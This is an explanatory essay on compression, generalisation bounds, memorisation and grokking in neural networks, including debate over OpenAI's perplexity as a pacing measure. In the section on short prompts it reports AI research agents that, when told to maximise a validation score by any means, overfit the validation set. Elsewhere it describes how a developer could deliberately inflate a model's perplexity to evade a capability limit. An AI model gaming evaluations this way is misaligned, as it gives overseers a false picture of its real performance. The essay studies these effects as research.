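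So a neural network can achieve real compression even when every byte is counted, which counters the suspicion that large models only appear to compress because their weights are a hidden copy of the data. However, he compared designs on the first tenth of the same file, and the score does not count the information gained from that search. But choosing a design can add only a tiny amount of information compared with the roughly 895 million bytes saved.

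### Do better compressors perform better on other tasks?

Matt Mahoney, who runs the benchmark, argues that predicting Wikipedia well goes together with being useful, because spelling, grammar and the relationships between things all make the next word more predictable. A program would eventually have to capture all of them to compress text well.

Early evidence for this came from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), in which Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public language models from different organisations. The models' average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text from outside their training data.

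Bigger models tend to both compress better and score higher, so size could explain the link between the two. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, separated size from compression by comparing models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, at the same pretraining loss. The models performed about equally well on other tasks, which suggests that the loss matters more than how a model reached it. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to climb. But Du and colleagues kept the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the architecture fixed, and compared models straight after pretraining.

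Even under those conditions, the loss predicts average ability better than it predicts any particular skill. For example, further training might raise the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 0.2 to 0.3, and that of one wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. The loss on the right answer would fall from 1.61 to 1.20, but the model's top choice would now be wrong. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while the benchmark score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the other options.

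### OpenAI's record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the stronger claim that modern AI consists mostly of training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that the many other techniques developers use only harness the intelligence this produces. If he is right, progress in compression should drive progress in everything else.

Pachocki's evidence is OpenAI's own history. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019. The published figures for its own code, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are approximate log-perplexities per token: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

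In terms of compression, these steps look small. A log-perplexity of 0.99 is 1.43 bits per token and 0.76 is 1.10, so the later model's compressed version of the same code would be only 23% smaller. But most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so a large improvement on the hard ones may barely change the average. Suppose that one token in fifty requires the model to work out what the program does, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 0.001 to 0.5, with no change elsewhere. The average loss falls by only 0.12 nats, yet the better model can do something its predecessor could not. The average would fall by the same amount if the model gave every correct token a 13% higher probability, perhaps because it had picked up the company's formatting habits, so we can't tell from the average alone which improvement occurred.

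The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable even in principle. If the minimum on this code were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error. If it were zero, the same step would remove about a sixth. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the unknown minimum among the measure's weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

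Cotra and Denain, who analysed the record for the evaluation organisation METR, estimate that the loss began to fall roughly seven times faster in February 2026. If ability simply followed compression, it should have improved slowly until then and quickly afterwards. The mathematical breakthroughs did come after the speed-up, but ability had also grown a lot before it. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, yet had almost the same loss. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

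In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the kink. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep fall could then reflect delayed gains arriving together rather than a lasting new trend. The cause of the delay matters less for the link between compression and ability than the fact that ability improved for more than two years while compression barely did.

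### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point using particular models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan accepts that pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text and can forecast how strong the model will be at the end of pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures, with ability measured as a score on Anthropic's internal capability index.

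| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

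The GPT-4.5 row is the most informative because neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher, as the compression view implies. However, o1 and o3 both scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite their worse losses. Better compression went with more ability when post-training was broadly similar, but post-training made a bigger difference than this improvement in compression.

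These comparisons do not refute Pachocki, who, according to overfeed.news, had already granted that a model's perplexity does not fall when it writes out its reasoning before answering. He can say that GPT-4o and o3 had the same underlying intelligence and that OpenAI had learned to use more of it. But then the loss measures a model's potential, and nobody can predict from it what the finished model will do.

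Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, put a number on the part that loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a linear equation:

$$\text{ability} \approx a + b \times \text{log-perplexity of the base model} + c \times \text{release date}$$

Ability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation among the models. The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models start from base models that predict text equally well, and one comes out a year later, the later one should score about that much higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so improvement at fixed perplexity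 was 52% of the full rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

This is better evidence than OpenAI's record. Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The choice of text hardly changed the result, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's curve that its recent models predict code better mainly because they trained on more of it.

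However, this does not establish that compression causes the other 48%. The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those eighteen months, including post-training methods and data. If the perplexity measurements are noisy, the equation will attribute some of the true effect of compression to the date. Because the equation adds the two effects, it also cannot represent post-training working better on a better base model, as Pachocki's talk of harnessing roughly implies. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

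### When the number moves and the ability does not

Two models that predict text equally well can have different perplexities because they split it into different numbers of tokens. If both compress a passage to 500 bits, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the first has a loss of 2.5 bits per token and the second 2.0. Taylor and McCoy studied 19 models in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* and found that tokenization could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the perplexity per token of Anthropic's models look lower. Dividing the total loss by bytes of text instead of tokens, as Greene did, solves this problem, but the two companies' published losses are still not comparable because each company tests on its own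 code.

OpenAI's curve may have a similar flaw. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve does not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, and adds that the held-out dataset is small. Both problems would make comparisons between GPT-4 and its successors less reliable, but neither could easily explain why three closely related Claude models have similar losses but different abilities.

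A developer could also raise a model's perplexity on purpose. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. A developer could do this less conspicuously by making the model give certain tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 20.7 on the natural-log scale, and if they make up 1% of the text, they add about 0.2 to the average loss. That is most of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce new mathematics. The altered model could still write proofs just as well, provided it could phrase them without those tokens. A company might also train a model to fill in blanks rather than predict the next token,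 and its next-token loss would then be a poor measure of what it had learned.

All of these tricks make a capable model look like a poor compressor, so a high loss is weak evidence that a model lacks ability. But none of them can produce a low loss, in bits per byte, on text written after training. To achieve that, the model has to give high probabilities to sequences of words it has never seen, which it can do only if something it learned from old text also holds in the new text.

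## Why a model with a short description should hold on new data

Compression can explain generalisation only if a model with a short description does about as well on new data as on its training data, and if training tends to find such models. The first claim is a theorem with a short proof. The second is an empirical claim about neural networks, and researchers disagree about how far it holds and why.

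### The Occam bound

The theorem is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A model that guesses twenty yes-or-no labels at random has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting them all right. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a perfect score if the model was chosen before anyone saw the labels, but a plausible one if it was the best of a million models tried. Twenty bits are just enough to tell a million models apart. A shorter description allows fewer candidates, which makes it less likely that one of them would fit the labels by luck.

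The proof starts with a single model, fixed before anyone draws the n training examples. Its training error is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, so it will probably be close to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact:

$$P(\text{true error} \ge \text{training error} + t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

But training picks the model after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every model it might pick. There are at most 2^L models with descriptions of L bits. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any of these models looks better than it is by t or more is at most 2^L times the right-hand side above. Setting this product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model of L bits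 satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Wilson proves a version that covers descriptions of every length at once. Each model gets a share of δ equal to 2^−L times δ. As long as no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ, and the formula stays the same.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these results:

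| Description length | What that many bits could hold | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | nothing (one model, fixed in advance) | 0.005 |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters of plain text | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 1,250 characters of plain text | 0.26 |
| 166,000 bits | 50,000 random labels from ten classes | 1.07 |
| 160 million bits | five million 32-bit weights | 33 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the last two rows guarantee nothing. This is correct for a network that has memorised random labels, since its description cannot be made much shorter and it is useless on new images. Unlike a measure of capacity, the bound can therefore distinguish memorising from learning, but only if networks trained on true labels have shorter descriptions. Storing each weight in 32 bits gives both networks equally long descriptions.

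### Kolmogorov complexity and PAC-Bayes

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*). A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of any file from which a computer can rebuild a model gives an upper limit. To apply the bound, researchers can train a network, compress it, and count the bits in the file.

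Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. Wilson considers this negligible, since a translator takes up kilobytes and datasets can take up terabytes. But for CIFAR-10 it matters, because a single kilobyte corresponds to a gap of 0.24. The bound holds for any language fixed before anyone sees the data. This condition is needed because a language designed afterwards could describe the trained network in one bit.

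PAC-Bayes theory extends the argument from single models to probability distributions over models. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a distribution P, the prior. Training then leads to another distribution Q, the posterior. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard theorem, which for error rates reads:

$$\text{average true error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

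The averages are over models drawn from Q, and the KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. Suppose one region of the possible weights holds a thousandth of the prior probability, and every network in it fits the data well. If Q draws only from that region, in proportion to the prior, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about ten bits, however many digits it would take to write down any one network in it.

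Weights that can vary without raising the loss much therefore take very few bits to describe. This is one reason researchers associate generalisation with flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. However, flatness is an imperfect guide because it depends on how the model is parameterised, and Wilson notes that one can easily construct flatter solutions that generalise no better.

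### Bounds for image classifiers

These theorems are decades old, but for years they gave useless bounds for neural networks. Wilson credits Dziugaite and Roy with an early success in 2017, an informative PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on handwritten digits. The bound became uninformative when the labels were noisy, as it should.

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues added random noise, a tenth of the size of the real signal, to the input of one layer of an image classifier. The noise faded as it passed through the later layers. This property makes trained networks compressible, because a cruder copy of a layer will do nearly as well if later layers suppress its errors. The team could therefore replace each layer's weights with fewer numbers. A compressed network with q adjustable numbers, each with r possible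 values, takes q log₂ r bits to describe, so the same counting argument applies. Their generalisation bounds were orders of magnitude better than earlier ones.

According to Wilson, by 2022 Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee with at least 95% probability that a network with millions of parameters mislabels at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Running a network on the 10,000 test images measures its error more precisely, to within about 1.2 percentage points at the same confidence, but this shows only that the network generalises, not why. The bound uses no test images, so a short description and a good fit to the training data are enough to guarantee 83.4% accuracy on a task where guessing achieves 10%.

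### Bounds for language models

Text is harder to handle because the simple proof needs independent examples, and the words in a document depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues first counted each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so they had to compress the models more than a hundredfold. According to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, this severely reduced the models' performance. Lotfi's group then switched to counting tokens. The newer bounds concern how well a model would predict a newly sampled next token in each of the contexts it trained on.

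Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound and applied it to the openly released Pythia language models. They used versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power. For a typical model with weights rounded to three bits and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they calculated that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 on the natural-log scale. About 1.2 of this comes from the model's description length, 0.5 from an adjustment that keeps every token's probability above zero, and most of the rest from rounding.

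The training loss in this example is about 2, so the true loss is at most 3.8. This corresponds to a perplexity of at most 45, meaning the model's predictions are at worst as uncertain as an even choice among 45 tokens. The guarantee is loose, since the perplexity on the training data is about 7, but it is still far better than the 50,000 of random guessing. Larger models get tighter guarantees because their losses vary less from token to token and rounding harms them less.

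However, these bounds do little to explain the puzzle of the random-label experiment. At 20 training tokens per parameter and four bits per weight, a model contains only 0.2 bits per training token, so it has no room to memorise most of the text. Much of the bounds' strength therefore comes simply from the model having few parameters relative to its data. The small Inception network in that experiment, in contrast, had 33 parameters per image.

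Finzi and colleagues also estimated the information in the models without counting parameters. They subtracted the length of the training data when encoded with the finished model from its length in a prequential code, which encodes each piece before the model trains on it. The difference, called the regret, is the number of extra bits needed because the model was still learning. In the earlier example, the learner used 3.17 bits to encode a run of eight *a*s. By the end, it gave another *a* a probability of 9/10. Encoding the whole run with that probability would have taken 1.22 bits, so the regret was 1.95 bits.

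For Pythia, the regret grew roughly with the square root of model size, while the amount of training text grew in direct proportion to size, so larger models picked up less information per token. At Pythia's sizes, this estimate gives a looser bound than counting four-bit weights, but the trend suggests that it would give the tighter one somewhere above 20 billion parameters. The team acknowledges that this does not explain why the models contain so little information. The estimate follows from the shape of the loss curve, which itself needs an explanation.

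### Short descriptions for a knowledgeable reader

A description can also be short because it leaves out what the reader already knows. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied models that classify another model's output as safe or unsafe. They left an existing safety model unchanged and trained only a few additional numbers, called an adaptor. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adaptor took 80 bits: one two-bit number for each of 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale. With 10,000 labelled examples, the plain Occam bound would limit the gap to about 0.05. Across five safety models and four benchmarks, the size of the adaptor affected the strength of the guarantees more than the size of the underlying model did.

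The 8 billion parameters add nothing to the description length because they were fixed before the examples arrived. Leaving them out is legitimate as long as the underlying model did not train on those examples, but such training is hard to rule out for a public benchmark. Because the bound leaves these parameters out, it explains only why the adaptation generalises, and the underlying model's abilities need a separate explanation.

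In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) applied the idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best validation score could pick one that works well only on those validation examples. To test for this, one agent searched for a good model, a second summarised the winning strategy in a short prompt, and a third tried to reproduce the result using only the prompt and the training data.

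Across eight datasets, prompts of 32 tokens preserved most of the performance. One language-modelling strategy with about thirty non-standard choices still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8, which left no room for details such as the batch size. When the researchers told agents to maximise the validation score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This advantage disappeared when another agent worked from a short prompt, so the method did not make every strategy look compressible.

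The formal guarantee for a 32-token prompt is weak because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of 0.19. A different experiment gave a stronger guarantee by telling the searching agent only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers by the seventh improvement, equivalent to 24 bits. The gap is then at most 4.7 percentage points. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

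### The compressed copy and the deployed model

Most of these guarantees cover only the compressed copy of a model, but people use the original, as Arora and colleagues themselves pointed out. The two behave similarly on the training data, but that doesn't mean they will on other data.

Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, so the bounds describe models that people might use. This is convincing for four-bit language models, which are in everyday use, but less so for copies a hundred times smaller. Bazinet and colleagues offer a more general solution. They find a simple surrogate with a strong guarantee on its error, then measure how often it disagrees with the original on fresh examples, which need no labels. If the surrogate errs on at most 12% of cases and the two models disagree on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 15%. This holds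 however complicated the original is, although a low disagreement rate implies that the original computes nearly the same function as the simple surrogate.

The Occam bound is an example of uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every model in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter raised a deeper problem with such guarantees in 2019. They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and the networks made few errors on new points. But when they moved every training point onto the other sphere and switched its label to match, the networks got nearly all of them wrong. The moved points are just as typical a sample as the original ones. So a network with a low true error can still get nearly all of a typical dataset wrong, and no useful guarantee can cover all such networks and all such datasets.

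Hoeffding's inequality bounds deviations in both directions, so a network with a short description could not behave like this. The example therefore implies that the exact trained network contains detail specific to its training points that no short description can capture. Only an approximation of the network can have a strong Occam bound. This limits the compression account to the claim that training produces something close to a simple model, plus complications that rarely matter on new data.

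### Compressed weights and compressed representations

"Compression" can refer to the data, as in a text compressor, or to the weights, as in the Occam bound. It can also refer to a network's internal representations, the numbers a hidden layer produces for each input. Tishby and colleagues' information bottleneck theory holds that a good layer discards most of the information about its input and keeps what helps predict the label. For example, a layer in a cat-and-dog classifier might discard the background of each photograph.

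In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit their labels and then go through a long compression phase, in which the hidden layers lose information about the input. They credited this phase with generalisation. Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018, tracing the apparent compression to tanh, the function that those networks applied in each layer. Tanh levels off for large inputs, so many different inputs produce almost the same output. Networks with ReLU, a more common function that does not level off in this way, generalised well without a compression phase.

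A compressed representation also doesn't guarantee a simple model. A layer could store every training photograph in a lookup table and output 0 for each cat and 1 for each dog. Its output would be a single bit, about as compressed as a representation can be, but the table would be huge and useless for new photographs. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a published counterexample of this kind and a later correction to the theory of representations by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which adds a term for the complexity of the part of the network that produces the representation. Yang's team proved that the description length of the weights sets an upper limit on this term, so the corrected theory depends partly on the compression of weights.

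Yang and colleagues then tested the prequential regret as a measure of complexity on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. For the gap in loss, the best measure based on representations alone reached 0.72, and Kawaguchi's corrected measure reached 0.84. A direct estimate of the information in the weights reached only 0.25, which the team attributes to that information being hard to estimate. On 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the regret again correlated strongly with the gap.

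The high correlation is weaker evidence for the compression account than it appears. To calculate the regret, the team split the training set into 40 blocks and scored each block after the first with a network trained only on earlier blocks, so each score is in effect a test on new images. Subtracting the final training loss gives something very like a running total of generalisation gaps, which we would expect to predict the final gap.

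The team's theorem linking regret to the description length of the weights also has a condition that nobody can check directly and that fails under strong memorisation. The generalisation bound for deterministic training does not give a usable number either, because it counts the length of a description that lists which examples were in the training set. A model with that list could be right on every training example and wrong on every other example, so the bound always permits a test error of 100%.

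### Whether training finds short descriptions

The best evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from a system small enough to analyse in full. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 128 possible cases, so a function that answers yes or no in each case is a string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. "Always no" is a string of zeros, while most of the others look like coin tosses. Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. As Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the probability of a function f fell exponentially with its complexity K(f):

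$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here a and b are constants, and K is computed with a compression method related to the one gzip uses. The bias exists before any training, because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. The bias also connects to the Occam bound. If a sender and a receiver generate the same sequence of random networks, the sender can identify a function by the position of the first network that computes it. A function with probability 2^−L first appears after about 2^L draws, so its position takes about L bits.

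The link between good generalisation and a bias toward simplicity might still be a coincidence. Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the bias, which is weaker in tanh networks that start with larger random weights. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 cases perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network generalised well and the weakly biased one did significantly worse.

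Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, but the average probability is so small that they still came up only about once in thirty trillion draws. The number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity, and the weak bias could not make up for that. In the strongly biased network, the bias almost cancelled out this growth, so simple and complicated functions were about equally common overall. This also explains how enormous capacity can be harmless. When the team allowed increasingly complicated functions, the random learner's errors rose steadily, but those of the strongly biased network barely changed once the allowed functions included the target.

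Neither network did well when the target function was very complicated. On average over all possible targets, no learner beats any other, so a preference for simplicity helps only if most real targets are simple. Wilson cites evidence that real data do tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that larger networks have a stronger bias toward it. Such claims are harder to test on photographs, because complexity is much harder to define for a photograph than for a 128-bit string. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several incompatible measures from earlier work, including how straight a network's decision boundaries are, and distinguishes the role of simplicity bias in different image tasks.

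Researchers also disagree about whether the bias comes from the network's design or from gradient descent. Wilson favours the design, and cites experiments in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fit the training data. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with more careful controls and found that the randomly drawn networks did worse. Another group, using methods from molecular physics, found support for Wilson's view.

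Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sides had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training examples, because random guessing takes far too long with more. To estimate how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training and test accuracy, including very rare combinations, Pakman's team used a random walk through the possible weights that steers away from combinations it has already visited often. Across training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. Gradient descent may therefore matter most when data are scarce. The networks were small and their weights could take only two values, so the result may not carry over to large models.

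Training does not necessarily find the shortest description available, because gradient descent can fail to find a rule even when it can be written as a short program. Shaw and colleagues wrote a training objective that explicitly rewards short descriptions and built a Transformer by hand to solve an algorithmic task. This network was highly compressible, generalised well and did well on the objective, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find a similar solution. Shaw and colleagues add that work on compressing networks has not yet produced a description-length penalty that reliably improves generalisation.

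## Memorising the training data and learning its rules

When training fails to find a short rule, a network can still fit its data by storing the examples. Researchers have studied how networks come to learn a rule or store examples mainly through arithmetic tasks, where the rule is known in advance and its length is easy to compare with that of a table of answers. However, "memorisation" has at least three meanings, and a model can memorise in one sense but not in the others.

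### Three meanings of memorisation

Verbatim recall means reproducing a training passage word for word. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This test cannot show whether a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" stored the answer or worked it out.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead measure the information that a model holds about a particular example x. They compare the model's probability for x, p(x), with that of a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of data:

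$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the number of bits that the trained model saves when it encodes x, beyond what general knowledge would save. They distinguish it from what the model has learned about the data in general. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. A reference model that can do arithmetic needs few bits for the value of 2¹⁰⁰, so very little of that value counts as memorised.

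The third meaning is overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data as a whole than on new data. A model can recite a few passages without overfitting noticeably if they make up a tiny part of its training data. It can also hold information about passages that it cannot recite. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the loss on a passage was quite a reliable sign of whether the model had trained on it, even though the model could not recite any of the passages.

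Training a model to reconstruct data does not by itself imply memorisation in any of the three senses, because general rules can also make real text more probable. But a model can reconstruct a text perfectly only if it has stored the details that rules can't predict, such as a stranger's phone number. Perfect reconstruction of ordinary text would therefore require memorisation in the first two senses. Large language models are far from reconstructing most of their training text perfectly.

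### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues measured storage separately from learning by training small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 35,600 sequences.

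Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the bits in a weight store nothing about the data. The figure also depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used the same approach on small Transformers that learned random labels and found only 0.785 bits per parameter.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, can store about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it can store about 0.002 bits per training token, a hundredth of the figure for the Pythia models.

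Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, after removing all duplicates. Models again filled their capacity with details of particular passages. Once the data exceeded that capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the loss on new text began to improve. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their remaining successes came from generalisation.

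This pattern is a form of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. In these experiments, test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. The team suggests that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between them.

This explains the final drop better than it explains the rise before it. It also doesn't explain the better-known version of double descent, in which the dataset stays fixed and the model grows. Test error then peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and falls again as the model gets larger. Limited capacity cannot cause that fall, because larger models have more capacity. A bias toward simple functions is a better candidate explanation, and some experiments suggest that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

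### A table or a rule

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, adding 20 hours to 100 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and each answer takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, so a complete table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The expression "(a+b)%113", which many programming languages accept, has nine characters, or 72 bits. The table is about 1,200 times longer, although a fair comparison would also count the part of the programming language that evaluates the expression.

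In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on some of the entries in tables like this one and tested them on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known example, the network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000. Its accuracy on the other half became nearly perfect only after almost a million steps. The team named this delayed generalisation grokking.

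The less data the network had, the longer it took to generalise. On a related task, when the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table. That rule is barely longer than the others, so gradient descent failed to find a rule with a short description, as it did on Shaw and colleagues' task.

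### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer Transformer that trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Its method treats each number as an angle, and adds numbers by adding rotations:

1. For a frequency k, the network turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
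2. It multiplies and combines these to get the sine and cosine of 2πk(a+b)/113, using the identity cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With a = 100, b = 20 and c = 7, a+b−c is 113, which makes a whole number of turns at every frequency, so the cosine is always 1. A single frequency would in principle be enough, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

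Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network computes sums in this way. Networks with other designs can learn somewhat different versions of this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple perceptrons use nearly every available frequency.

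Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also track how it developed during training. For about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network only memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, the rotation method developed gradually, although performance on new sums hardly changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and test accuracy rose sharply. The sudden improvement known as grokking therefore came at the end of a gradual process, because the memorised answers had been interfering with a rule that already worked.

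*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes much of the shift from memorising to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Training finds a memorising circuit first, but weight decay favours a generalising circuit that achieves the same result with smaller weights. Only the memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it covers, which would explain why extra data speeds up the shift.

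Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step example had no weight decay. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026), perceptrons grokked at about the same time with or without weight decay.

### Does the description get shorter?

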